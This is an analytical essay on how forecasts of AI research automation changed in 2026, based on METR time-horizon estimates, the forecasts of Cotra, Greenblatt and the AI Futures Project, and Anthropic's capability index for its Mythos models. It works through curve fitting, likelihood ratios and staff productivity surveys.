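Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On 20 February METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, compared with 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the same suite. Taken at face value, these estimates imply a doubling time of less than two months.

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The software was supposed to find the curve that best matched each model's successes and failures, but it also applied a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, which made every curve too shallow. Opus 4.6 did well on most tasks, and METR had few long tasks to show where it would start to fail, so the shallower curve reached a 50% success rate only at much longer task lengths. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's horizon fell to about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3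 to 66 hours.

The January doubling times predate this correction, which would change them by only a few days. At 89 days per doubling, the frontier had doubled nearly eight times since the start of 2024, and a 20% cut removes only about a third of a doubling.

Other choices matter more for Opus 4.6 itself. In an analysis of its own method, METR treated Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This is better than its real record, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to account for a few failures on easy tasks.

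METR also recalculated the horizons without the tasks it has published, about 15% of the suite. For most models this changed the 50% horizon by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench's AI research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 passed on every attempt after Opus 4.5 had failed every time. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

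The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably take somewhat less time than recorded. Adjusting for this would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by perhaps 25% to 40%, though METR warns against relying on those figures.

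If the correction put Opus 4.5's time horizon between 4 hours 16 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes, and leaving out the public tasks hardly changed it, then Opus 4.6 is roughly on trend on the private tasks alone. The rise to 7 hours 11 minutes would imply a doubling time of 100 to 180 days. Whether Opus 4.6 looks like a break from the trend therefore depends on a handful of tasks.

The measure is generally poor at separating models released close together. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026), the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better.

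Cotra also avoided relying on the exact horizon, and looked instead at 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them in at least one of six attempts, and four in all six. This is good reason to think the model could do many day-long tasks, even though the upper end of the interval around its horizon means very little. Within about a month of introducing the enlarged suite, METR described it as nearly saturated.

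### A curve that levels off

In the same month, a paper appeared that would have removed most of the left tail. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the time horizons of 15 frontier models:

$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here *d* is a model's release date, *γ* is the ceiling, and the other two parameters set the steepness and timing of the rise. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and slows afterwards. The best fit put that point on 6 June 2025, so by that estimate growth was already slowing.

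The curve implies a low ceiling, about 200 minutes, if the frontier was halfway up it in June 2025. The frontier was then at about 100 minutes on METR's original suite, between o3's 94 and the 109 that Grok 4 reached in July. The paper's data ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025 with a horizon of 173 minutes. Opus 4.5 had already reached 289 minutes on the same suite before the paper came out. Opus 4.5's interval included 200 minutes, but the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval was 5.3 hours on the newer suite, far above 200 minutes.

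Ge and colleagues also had a more flexible model, which multiplies separate sigmoids for a language model's basic ability and its reasoning ability. They showed mathematically that a product of staggered sigmoids can keep growing for a long time, with each new technology taking over as the previous one levels off. This model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026 and stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Opus 4.6 is therefore much weaker evidence against it than against the single curve.

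They acknowledged that it was not fair to compare the sigmoid's much smaller error with that of METR's straight line. They had tested each curve on the same data they had used to fit it, and their curves had more parameters than the line. They also measured errors in minutes, which gives the few longest horizons most of the influence, whereas METR had fitted its line to logarithms. They presented a plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they also considered plausible.

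METR rejects logistic curves for a related reason. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so a small change in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a broader claim in its title. Uncertainty about the curve's shape is a reason to keep some probability on slow progress, and equally a reason not to dismiss superexponential growth.

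### Cotra's revised forecast

By March, Cotra thought her January forecast was much too low. She guessed that by the end of 2026 AI agents would have a time horizon of over 100 hours on the kind of software tasks in METR's suite, if anyone could still measure it. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 100 requires just over three doublings in less than eleven months, or one about every 107 days. That is the pace of 2025, so her guess assumes no further acceleration.

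She also saw a reason it might accelerate. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project is easier to split up, and a project that takes several years of labour nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers and divide much larger projects among the others.

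Her colleague Tom Cunningham therefore suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, instead of one person. The two times are similar for short tasks but may diverge rapidly for long ones. If so, the usual time horizon could grow superexponentially even while the underlying ability improved at a steady rate. Cotra doubted that the division of labour would fully work, because splitting a six-month project into pieces that people could do without understanding the whole might itself take two months.

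In January she had given a 10% chance to full automation of AI research by the end of 2026. She defined this as the point at which an AI company could dismiss all its researchers and engineers and lose only 25% of its speed of progress. Other forecasters, including some who generally expected faster progress than she did, told her 10% seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6 came out, she again thought it was about right. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt put the chance of what Anthropic calls "powerful AI", a different milestone, at around 6% by early 2027.

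Cotra still thought automation was much more likely within three or five years than in 2026, because AI systems seemed worse than human researchers at judgment and creativity. But she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled out automation in 2026. In November 2025, when the longest horizon was about two hours, a colleague at METR could argue from the trend that automation would not happen soon. A few months later, Cotra thought that argument was much weaker.

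Part of this change happened because forecasters lost a source of reassurance. When a test becomes too easy, forecasters are less certain how capable the models are, so they put more probability on very early dates as well as very late ones. The left tail can therefore grow without direct evidence that AI research is close to being automated.

### Greenblatt's reversal

In an April post for Redwood Research on massive software tasks, Greenblatt said he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had mostly changed his mind in February.

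The milestone changed slightly too. His 30% was for AI contributing more to a company's AI research than all its human researchers do, though they could still be useful. He gave perhaps 26% for full automation, where dismissing the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. It is therefore fairest to compare 15% with 26%. He had started 2025 at 25%.

The rise from 15% to 26% roughly doubled the odds, from 0.18 to 0.35, so all the new evidence had about the same effect on his estimate as a single observation with a likelihood ratio of 2. He described these probabilities as unstable, and had moved towards longer timelines in the week before publishing.

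One of his reasons was that several recent models had surprised him. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2's coding version were significantly better than he had expected. He did not think that meant much by itself, because some models are bound to be large jumps. But Opus 4.6 again exceeded his expectations, even after he had taken the earlier models into account, and OpenAI's next coding models probably did too.

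He had also seen AI complete enormous software projects whose results a program could check quickly and cheaply. He gave AI agents two projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years, and spent an hour or two writing guidance for them. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one project, they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, though their version had bugs and lacked some features. The code in both projects was poor. Claude had also written a C compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions, almost entirely without human help.

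Such projects suit AI because an agent can write tests and revise its work until they pass. A bad early decision rarely ruins the result. As of 1 March, Greenblatt tentatively put the 50% horizon on these tasks at between a month and several years, provided they did not require new ideas. The horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter.

He admitted that he had badly misjudged this. He had expected the horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but it seemed to be about 20 times as long, and he thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. For a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, a factor of 4 gives 48 hours, while a factor of 20 gives 240 hours, or about six working weeks. He had not properly considered that when work is easy to check, companies can use the checks to train a model, and the model can then use them to correct its own work.

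Greenblatt thought the horizon on these tasks was already growing superexponentially, because an agent that keeps finding and fixing its mistakes can work on a project of almost any length. In August he had expected this effect to begin later. Cotra's point about divisible projects weakens the inference somewhat. If a year-long project is a list of small repairs, completing it shows less about whether an agent can handle a task that can't be split up.

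He also expected companies to use much more training compute in 2026, probably mostly for pretraining, and to get large returns from it. In August he had taken GPT-5's small size as a sign that pretraining gave weak returns. He had expected 2026 to be a bit slower than 2025, but now expected it to be faster. This forecast was about models nobody had yet tested, so it is weaker support than the completed projects.

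Most AI research is unlike the software projects that impressed Greenblatt. Experiments are often expensive to run, and choosing or interpreting them requires judgment. AI could already write optimised code from a precise description or improve a company's internal tools, but speeding up that work would soon leave another part of the research as the bottleneck. When Greenblatt gave his agents a hard AI research task, they made from a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They mostly made small adjustments, produced few good ideas and wasted time waiting for experiments to finish.

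He also cited other evidence against short timelines. Better software for organising the agents would probably help on METR's tasks, but he thought most of the agents' failures came from real limits in ability. AI systems' judgment was improving much more slowly than their ability to act on their own. He suspected that judgment depended largely on pretraining, which was advancing perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. He estimated that horizons were two or three times shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies than on METR's suite.

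In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader asked Greenblatt about the size of his revision. The 80% horizon was doubling about every 125 days, and the reader calculated that it would reach a month in February 2029, only about six months earlier than Greenblatt had forecast after GPT-5. With a working month of 160 hours, the date would be around the middle of 2028. Yet Greenblatt had brought his median date for full automation forward by about two years, to early 2031. He replied that he now expected faster progress, more help from AI in AI research, and an earlier start to superexponential growth. Much of the revision therefore came from how he expected the trend to change.

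### New models or new modelling

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved in both directions within a few months, for different reasons. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the *AI 2027* model had, mostly because the forecasters had improved the modelling. This later forecast came shortly after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, while measured progress was speeding up.

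Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave earlier dates for the automated coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

They had switched to Time Horizon 1.1 and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. They attributed this to METR's new suite, the new models and a closer look at old data, without saying how much each contributed. The new suite alone had shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 by 18%, the same percentage by which Lifland's estimate fell. This may be a coincidence, but it could also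 mean that the new models account for little of his change.

Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years of work to one. This change affects the forecast less than the shorter doubling time does. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, about 12.3 doublings short of three working years. Shortening each doubling from 5.5 months to 4 brings that date forward by about 18 months, and lowering the target to one year brings it forward by another 6. These are only rough proportions, because the full forecasting model also allows for changing doubling times and for AI speeding up research.

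| Revision | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automation of coding 3 to 5 years later | Modelling |
| METR, January 2026 | Doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days | New tasks |
| METR, March 2026 | Opus 4.6 from 14.5 to 12 hours | Corrected statistics |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Required 80% horizon from 3 years to 1 | Opus 4.6 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, early 2026 | Doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 | New tasks, new models and reanalysis |
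| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Full automation by the end of 2028 from 15% to about 26% | New models, large software projects and expected compute |

These revisions rest partly on the same evidence, so treating them as independent would count some of it twice. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates already include METR's new suite, for example, and Greenblatt relied on many of the same models.

Some of the evidence did not depend on METR's suite. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached an annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release. METR also had data from a new trial suggesting that recent AI tools materially sped up experienced developers, whereas those of early 2025 had slowed them down. It considered the trial unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or left out work they expected AI to speed up, which probably made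 the measured benefit too small. These results weaken some of the doubts of autumn 2025 about whether AI was useful in ordinary work, but they don't show when AI will automate research.

### Was the August 2025 update a mistake?

Greenblatt put less probability on the left tail in August 2025 because no sudden jump had appeared, and later evidence did not change that. He had thought very fast progress might mean an 8-hour horizon by that month. In November, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of only about 5 hours, even on the newer tasks.

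His forecast for the following years, a doubling every 170 days, looks less accurate. The horizon doubled about every 91 days between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, according to the figures METR published before its correction. Counting only the private tasks gives a doubling time of roughly 140 to 180 days, a range that includes his forecast. METR's data therefore suggest, but don't quite establish, that progress was faster than he expected.

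The arithmetic behind Greenblatt's doubts about 2029 had hardly changed by April. In August 2025, reaching an 80% horizon of 160 hours by the start of 2028 required a doubling about every 103 days. Starting from Opus 4.6, it required one about every 98 days, while the actual trend was around 125 days. The early dates still looked more plausible in April because he was less confident that the old trend would continue, and because AI had done large projects sooner than he expected.

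Although he could not have seen those projects in August, he needed no new data to work out that an agent with a good set of tests can correct its own mistakes. The factor of 4 was therefore partly a mistake in reasoning, and it probably made his 15% somewhat too low.

The reversal is not in itself a sign that the August update was wrong, because 15% could have been the right forecast in August and still have risen to 26% later. Suppose a 15% forecast will later either rise to 26% or fall to zero. For the average to stay at 15%, the chance of the rise must be 15/26, or 58%. Real forecasts have many more possible paths, but the chance of a coherent 15% forecast ever reaching 26% is at most 58%.

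The reduction from 25% to 15% was reasonable on the evidence available, though perhaps a few points too large. People who treated the absence of a jump as evidence that progress had stopped were wrong, because GPT-5 was on the existing trend. Their mistake would also have been hard to undo. Greenblatt's revision implies a likelihood ratio of 2, and with that ratio someone who had cut the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 to 5% would have raised it only to about 10%.

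## Claude Mythos and the difference between a jump and a faster trend, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners, for defensive work. It also scored well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models on a broad index of ability. This could have been a level shift, meaning that Anthropic gained a few months of progress once and then continued at its old pace, or a slope change, meaning that progress had become permanently faster.

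The difference matters a great deal for early dates. Suppose a milestone is 45 points away on an index that rises 15 points a year, so it is three years away. A one-time jump of 5 points shortens the wait by four months, to 32 months. If the pace also doubles after the jump, the wait falls to 16 months.

### How Anthropic measured the slope

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's abilities and risks, introduced an internal version of the ECI. This version applies Epoch AI's statistical method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. The internal and public data overlap very little, so scores on the Anthropic ECI are not comparable with public ones.

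Anthropic plotted its own models against their release dates, keeping only those that set a new record. It then fitted one straight line up to a chosen model and another from that model onwards, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and got ratios from 1.86 to about 4.3. An outside analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest ratios.

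| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

This range is not a margin of error. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later line is fitted to only two models, released 61 days apart, so it depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score.

A jump with no change of pace would also produce ratios like these. Suppose Mythos Preview was 5 points above the old line. Spread over the 134 days since Opus 4.5, those 5 points add about 14 points a year to the slope, for a ratio of 1.9. Over the 61 days since Opus 4.6, they add about 30 points a year, for a ratio of 2.9. The second ratio is higher only because the window is shorter. With a single model after the break, no choice of breakpoint can distinguish a jump from a faster trend.

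The figure of 4.28 also looks too high for the size of the jump. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 is at about 153 and Mythos Preview is at about 161, a gain of 8 points in two months. A gain of that size used to take about six months, but a slope of 67.4 points a year would give 11 points in two months. One possible reason for the difference is that the fitted line does not pass through Opus 4.6's own score.

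Anthropic acknowledged that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the score imprecise, and that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have raised or lowered it. When Anthropic left out groups of benchmarks or models, the upward bend remained, but its size varied significantly. Anthropic did not know whether the new slope would continue.

Anthropic's main concern was whether AI had caused the bend. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one, and the company concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross it, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and found that they had worked without significant help from the AI models of the time. It called this its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate publicly, because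 the research is confidential. It gave outside reviewers more detail.

Even if Anthropic is right about the cause, the gain could be either a jump or the start of a faster trend. A single human discovery produces a one-time jump, but a research team that has found a better way to make discoveries could produce a faster trend.

### Extrapolating from one jump

The outside analysis projected what would happen if progress continued at three times the old pace, about the middle of Anthropic's range. METR's time horizon, which had been doubling roughly every three months since 2024, would then double roughly every month.

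It also needed a starting point, because METR had not yet published a horizon for Mythos Preview. It multiplied two months by the highest ratio, 4.28, to get about 8.6 months of ordinary progress, or 2.86 doublings. Applied to Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, this gives 87 hours, a little over two working weeks. Seven more doublings by the end of 2026 would give about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Nearly nine months of the year remained, so the assumptions imply a longer horizon than that. In the AI Futures Project's model, a one-month doubling time leads to AI that can do all AI research by about February 2027.

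The 87-hour estimate is already doubtful. If the jump was worth six months of ordinary progress, as it appears from the chart, the time horizon doubled twice, to 48 hours. When Epoch AI launched its index, its rule of thumb was that 5 points corresponded to one doubling, which gives about 36 hours. The calculation also assumes that the time horizon and the Anthropic ECI keep rising together.

But the assumed slope matters much more than the starting point. Starting from 48 hours, doubling every three months gives about 370 hours at the end of 2026, or nine working weeks. Nearly all of the difference between nine weeks and five years therefore comes from treating the jump as a change in slope.

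*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* presents this as a hypothetical and says Mythos Preview is probably an outlier. It still gives roughly even odds that AI will be able to automate all AI research before 2028, if regulation or other constraints don't interfere. That is about twice Greenblatt's 26% from the same spring, even though his deadline was a year later. One reason is that the AI Futures Project's model gives a date of about August 2027 even with a milder speed-up, to a doubling every two months.

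### How much of a surprise belongs to the slope

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between ignoring a jump and extrapolating it. The gain between two releases can be written as

$$g = b\,\Delta t + J + \varepsilon$$

where *b* is the slope, *Δt* the time between the releases, *J* any real one-time jump and *ε* the measurement noise. The surprise is the difference between the measured gain and the gain the forecaster expected. If all three sources of uncertainty are normally distributed and independent, the share of the surprise that should go into the slope is

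$$w = \frac{(\sigma_b\,\Delta t)^2}{(\sigma_b\,\Delta t)^2 + \sigma_J^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

Each *σ* is the standard deviation of the quantity in its subscript. Because the formula includes *Δt*, a surprise over a short interval is weak evidence about the slope. Over two months, even a large change in the annual rate adds only a few points, so a big gain is more likely to come from noise or a jump than from a faster trend.

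Suppose the forecaster expects 15 points a year with a standard deviation of 7.5, so twice that pace is possible but unlikely. Jumps have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the noise in a measured gain has a standard deviation of 2. A model then gains 8 points in two months, a pace of 48 points a year. The expected gain was 2.5, so the surprise is 5.5 points. Under the formula, about 11% of the surprise, or 0.6 points, is attributed to the slope. That is about 3.5 points over a full year, so the estimated slope rises from 15 to 18.5. It would have risen to 24 if the forecaster had assumed that jumps never happen.

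The left tail changes more than the estimate. The probability that the true slope is at least 30 points a year, double the old rate, rises from about 2% to about 5%. So a forecaster can reasonably think Mythos Preview was probably a one-off and still put more than twice as much probability on the fastest scenarios as before.

The next release is much more informative about the slope than the jump itself. After a level shift, the next gain should match the old pace, and after a slope change it should match the new one. Take a trend of 15 points a year, a possible doubling to 30, and noise of 2 points in the measured gain between releases. If the later gain matches the old slope exactly, the likelihood ratio in favour of a level shift is

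$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(15\,t)^2}{2 \times 2^2}\right)$$

with *t* in years. The numerator is the square of the difference between the two predictions, so the evidence builds up very quickly.

| Time after the jump | Gain at the old slope | Gain at double the slope | Likelihood ratio, noise of 2 points | Likelihood ratio, noise of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.5 | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 5 | 10 | 23 | 4 |
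| 6 months | 7.5 | 15 | 1,100 | 23 |

With noise of 2 points, someone who initially thought a level shift and a doubling equally likely would still give the doubling a 31% probability after two months, but only 4% after four. The figure of 1,100 shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes perfectly normal noise, and a single badly measured model is much more likely than odds that large allow for. Still, waiting four months instead of two gives a forecaster far more than twice as much information.

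### The next data point

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, 63 days after Mythos Preview, together with Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with extra safeguards for general release. Rob Wiblin was struck by the April chart, because progress at twice the speed would mean AGI in half the time. In his early July podcast episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) explained that Mythos 5 had changed his reading of the chart. Mythos Preview had delivered about six months of progress in three, but the pace seemed to return to normal over the following two months. He stressed that he had only two data points.

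Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 supports his account of the scores. Mythos 5 scored 161.29 (95% interval 157.32 to 165.39), and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.91 (156.19 to 162.84). The gain of 2.4 points in 63 days equals about 14 points a year, slightly below the old trend. Anthropic concluded that progress was following the same line as before, "simply shifted up" by the jump, and that this was inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

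Anthropic recalculates the whole index for each report, so these scores can only be compared with each other. Subtracting the 161 on April's chart from June's 161.29 would wrongly suggest that progress had almost stopped.

If the two models' errors are independent, the published intervals imply about 2.7 points of noise in the gain. Since the models share many benchmarks, some of the error should cancel, so 2 points is also a reasonable estimate. The table compares the measured gain with the gain expected under several slopes.

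| Slope after Mythos Preview | Predicted gain in 63 days | Likelihood ratio for a level shift, noise of 2 points | Noise of 2.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old slope (15.5 a year) | 2.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.86 times the old slope | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 times | 8.0 | 53 | 9 |
| 4.28 times | 11.6 | over 40,000 | 350 |

Mythos 5 was therefore strong evidence against the most extreme readings of April's jump, including the doubling every month. It was very weak evidence against the low end of Anthropic's range, at which progress would still be nearly twice as fast as before. A ratio of about 2 is too small to justify the word "inconsistent". But the extreme slopes matter most for the left tail, and a forecaster who had given them much weight in April should have removed most of it in June.

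METR also tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and told Anthropic that the results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. This is useful outside support, but METR could not find an upper limit to the model's ability with these tasks and relied partly on information from Anthropic.

### Why the model after a record tends to disappoint

People usually ask whether a trend has broken after a model sets a surprising record, which selects for models whose scores benefited from luck. If a model scores 5.5 points above expectation, part of that is probably noise that won't carry over to the next model.

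Suppose real deviations from the trend have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the noise in one model's score has a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The noise figure is roughly what Anthropic's interval for Mythos Preview implies. Then about three quarters of the surprise in Mythos Preview's score is real, and the other 1.3 points are luck. The next measured gain should therefore be 1.3 points smaller than the true gain, whatever the slope of the trend. With this correction, the old pace predicts a gain of 1.4 points for Mythos 5, and 1.86 times the old pace predicts 3.7. The actual gain of 2.4 is almost midway, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1.

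This correction may be too large, because Anthropic's June recalculation drew on new results and could already have removed some of the luck. But the company also compared Mythos 5 with the highest score of any version of Mythos Preview, and the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Both effects make the follow-up look slower than it was.

Later models provide a better test. Anthropic measured Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 in late July, about three and a half months after Mythos Preview. The gain over that time would have been 4.6 points at the old slope and 8.5 points at 1.86 times the old slope. The actual gain was 3.2. Without the correction for luck, this favours the level shift by between 5 to 1 and 27 to 1, depending on the noise. But Opus 5 belongs to a smaller class of model than Mythos 5, so it may not be the best Anthropic could do. Anthropic saw no further change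 of slope in the result but called the picture inconclusive.

### What could have caused the jump

Wiblin's explanation is the model's size. He believes Anthropic trained Mythos from scratch as its biggest model ever, with perhaps five times as many parameters as the Opus models, though that figure is a rumour. Larger models perform better, so Anthropic could have got ahead of its old trend by training a model this large earlier than the trend implied.

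In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), published shortly before the Mythos announcement, Greenblatt wrote that he expected larger or better pretraining to account for much of the improvement in Mythos and in OpenAI's next model. In the comments he said he would have guessed beforehand that Mythos was 5 to 9 months of progress beyond Opus 4.6. Afterwards he put it at about 8 months. He had not written the guess down, and told readers to discount it for that reason. If he remembered correctly, he had little reason to change his view of the pace of progress, because he had already expected much of the jump.

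He had not applied that expectation consistently, though. He had estimated the 80% time horizon of the best internal models at a little under 2 hours, then raised this to 2.5 hours and later 3.5 to account for 8 months of progress. He called the inconsistency a dumb error. A forecaster can therefore anticipate a model correctly and still have to update when it is released.

Estimates of Mythos's training compute cast doubt on the idea that the model was ahead of its time. Greenblatt at first guessed that it took about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train, then halved the estimate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that 10²⁷ is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend. Anthropic may still have been ahead of its own earlier trend, or have caught up after a period of using less compute than its competitors. Either would produce a level shift, but no one outside the company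 has reliable compute figures for its recent models.

The rival explanation is that AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research. Its staff had used an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so if each model helped to build a better successor, later models should have risen progressively further above the old trend line. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on that line, and Mythos 5 was no further above it than Mythos Preview.

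Opus 4.7 is a poor test of whether AI assistance is compounding, since Anthropic announced it only nine days after Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 is a better test, but it came only three and a half months after staff first got access to Mythos, and Wiblin describes it as a further improvement of Mythos Preview, not a new model trained from scratch. A pretraining improvement that a researcher thought of in March with Mythos's help could hardly have affected it. The first large pretraining run planned with the help of Mythos-class models will be a much stronger test.

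Opus 5 complicates the explanation based on size. It was the first model of its class to score above the old trend, so by July Anthropic had reached Mythos-level scores without the full Mythos model. Anthropic may have applied what it learned from the larger model to Opus 5, or its smaller models may also have been improving faster.

### When jumps are part of the trend

Before looking at any follow-up, a forecaster needs to estimate how often jumps and slope changes occur. Wiblin expects every leading company to train a new biggest-ever model every year or two, as it gets more chips, with a similar jump each time. The public ECI shows only one lasting acceleration since 2022, around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Together, these suggest prior odds of two or three to one that a given jump is a level shift rather than a change in slope. The likelihood ratio of about 2 from Mythos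 5 raises those odds to roughly five to one. But one acceleration in four years is too little data to estimate a frequency well, and a prior based on many technologies over a longer period would be more trustworthy.

Calling a jump a one-time event can also mislead if such jumps happen regularly. If companies gain an extra 5 points every 18 months on top of 15 points a year, the long-run pace is 18.3 points a year. Someone who dismisses each jump as an exception will keep forecasting 15 points a year and will keep expecting progress later than it arrives.

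That calculation assumes that the old rate of 15 points a year included no such jumps. If it did include some, perhaps because earlier Claude generations also had large pretraining runs, then progress between jumps was slower than 15 points a year, and adding more jumps to the 15 points would count them twice. Anthropic's trend had looked steady since Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, which suggests that earlier jumps were small or that frequent releases had smoothed them out.

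A jump can also be temporary. If Anthropic merely trained a large model a few months early, and its compute then returns to its usual growth, the next models could fall back towards the old trend. Forecast dates several years away would then hardly change. Mythos 5 showed no return to the old trend, but two months is too short to see one.

### Did Mythos make Anthropic's staff four times as productive?

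Anthropic also asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with using no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about 4x. Anthropic took the result seriously and said it matched the company's experience, but estimated that this productivity gain sped up overall progress less than twofold, because research also needs compute to test ideas. Doubling the pace of progress would take a gain about ten times as large.

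Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He wrote that a fourfold uplift, taken literally, would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having all its technical staff work four times as fast without them, in meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. He calls this serial labour acceleration.

If he came to believe that figure, his median for the automated coder would move from 4 years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI R&D parity, his milestone for AI matching the human contribution to AI research, would move from 5 years to about 2.5. A median 2.5 years from April 2026 would make parity by the end of 2028 slightly more likely than not. That same month, he had given a very similar milestone just under a 30% chance of arriving by then, so believing the survey result would nearly double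 the left tail of his forecast.

Most of this change would come from Greenblatt concluding that AI was already closer to automating research than he had thought (a higher level), and much less would come from expecting faster progress (a steeper slope).

He considered a true fourfold acceleration very unlikely. His rough guess was a factor of 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and he thought Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

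One likely reason for the gap is that people, as Greenblatt points out in *My picture of the present in AI*, tend to ask how much longer their current work would take without AI. But they have moved towards tasks that AI does well, including some that were not worth doing before. Suppose a researcher used to split her week equally between coding and planning, and new tools make her coding ten times as fast. Her old week's work now takes 0.55 weeks, so she does it 1.8 times as fast. If she still codes for half the week and produces ten times as much code, her new week's work would take 5.5 weeks without AI. Both figures are correct, but 5.5 is a good measure of her output only if the extra code is as valuable as the rest.

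The survey was also informal. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic later disclosed it was an optional Slack poll with 130 responses. Staff chose from fixed options, and Anthropic warned against expecting reliable figures from quick reactions. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated a smaller effect, that AI doubled the value of their work in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier cases in which people had overestimated the benefit. METR suspected that the highest answers were exaggerated.

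A survey by Anthropic also fits the lower figures better. Only one of the 18 people it asked thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic also found that several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself were overstated. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Greenblatt and Anthropic also disagree about how much a given uplift speeds up progress. He multiplies the pace of algorithmic research by the labour acceleration *L* to the power 0.55, with compute for experiments held fixed. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect directly:

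$$\text{progress multiplier} = \tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

For *L* = 4 this gives about 1.75. He finds exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and they change the answer considerably.

| Exponent on labour | Progress at 1.55 times the labour | Progress at 4 times the labour | Labour acceleration needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
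| 0.7 | 1.24 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

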